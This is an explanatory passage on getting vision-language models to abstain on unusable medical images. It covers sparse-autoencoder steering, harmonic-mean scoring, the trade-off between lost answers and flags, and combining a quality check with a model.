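The training set needs the same kind of controls as a test set, or the model may learn to choose *U* for every blurred X-ray. The set could include the same blurred X-ray twice, labeled *A* for a question about a large effusion and *U* for one about a small nodule. It could also pair each question with both a readable and an unusable image. The model then couldn't infer the label from the image or the wording alone.

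*Dr. No* (2026) changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. The method uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that breaks the model's internal numbers into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers look for features linked to unanswerable questions, use them to detect such questions, and adjust the model's internal numbers to make it more likely to abstain.

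*Dr. No* tested its method with LLaVA 1.6, an older general VLM, on UNK-VQA, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions about images. It compared the method with confidence scores that reject uncertain answers. Those scores improved the overall result mainly by making the model refuse more often, so it answered fewer of the answerable questions correctly. The *Dr. No* method lost about as many correct answers but correctly abstained more often. It did worse than the best confidence scores in a test where the image and question still suggested a plausible answer. A clear X-ray with a leading question could pose the same difficulty.

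### Weighing flags against lost answers

The main measure in *Dr. No* is the harmonic mean of accuracy on answerable questions (*a*) and on unanswerable ones (*u*):

harmonic mean = 2*au* / (*a* + *u*)

The harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on readable images and its accuracy on unusable ones is low if either accuracy is low, so a model can't score well by always answering or always refusing. But it gives both kinds of question the same weight, which suits few clinics. For example, if training lowers a model's accuracy on readable scans from 70% to 60% and raises its detection rate on unusable ones from 10% to 50%, the harmonic mean rises from 17.5% to 54.5%.

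Suppose a hospital sends the model 1,000 scans, of which 50 are unusable. The trained model flags 25 of the unusable scans instead of 5, but it answers 570 of the readable scans correctly instead of 665. The hospital loses 95 correct answers to catch 20 more unusable scans, or nearly five for each. That may still be worthwhile if the lost answers became false flags, since a doctor can read those scans. If they became wrong diagnoses, training has probably made the model more dangerous.

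Developers therefore need to publish the gain on unusable images and the loss on readable ones together.

### Using two designs together

A hospital can combine designs so that each covers some of the other's failures. A quality check can stop images that are bad for every purpose, and a trained model can judge the rest against the question. If either one can flag a scan and their errors are independent, the combined rates are:

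detection rate = 1 − (1 − *D*₁)(1 − *D*₂)

false flag rate = 1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂)

Suppose the quality check detects 60% of unusable scans and wrongly flags 2% of usable ones, while the model detects 50% and wrongly flags 5%. Together they would detect 80% and wrongly flag 6.9%. In 1,000 studies, 50 of them unusable, they would make 40 correct flags and about 66 false ones. System B in the earlier scoring example also made 40 correct flags, but 95 false ones.

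It is optimistic to assume that the two programs' misses are independent. Both may easily catch heavy noise, and both may miss a ghost image of the skull that looks like anatomy. If the model detects only scans that the quality check has already stopped, the combined detection rate stays at 60%, while the model's false flags still add to the total. Running both programs on the same expert-labelled images would show how much their misses overlap.

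The designs can also share information before deciding. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* proposes limiting confidence to what the available evidence can support. A model might report 95% confidence in "no nodule" on a blurred X-ray, while a separate check finds that the blur would hide most small nodules and caps the confidence at 40%. With a threshold of 80%, the system would hand the case over. The cap has to depend on what the doctor asked, so this version also needs a check that takes the question as input.
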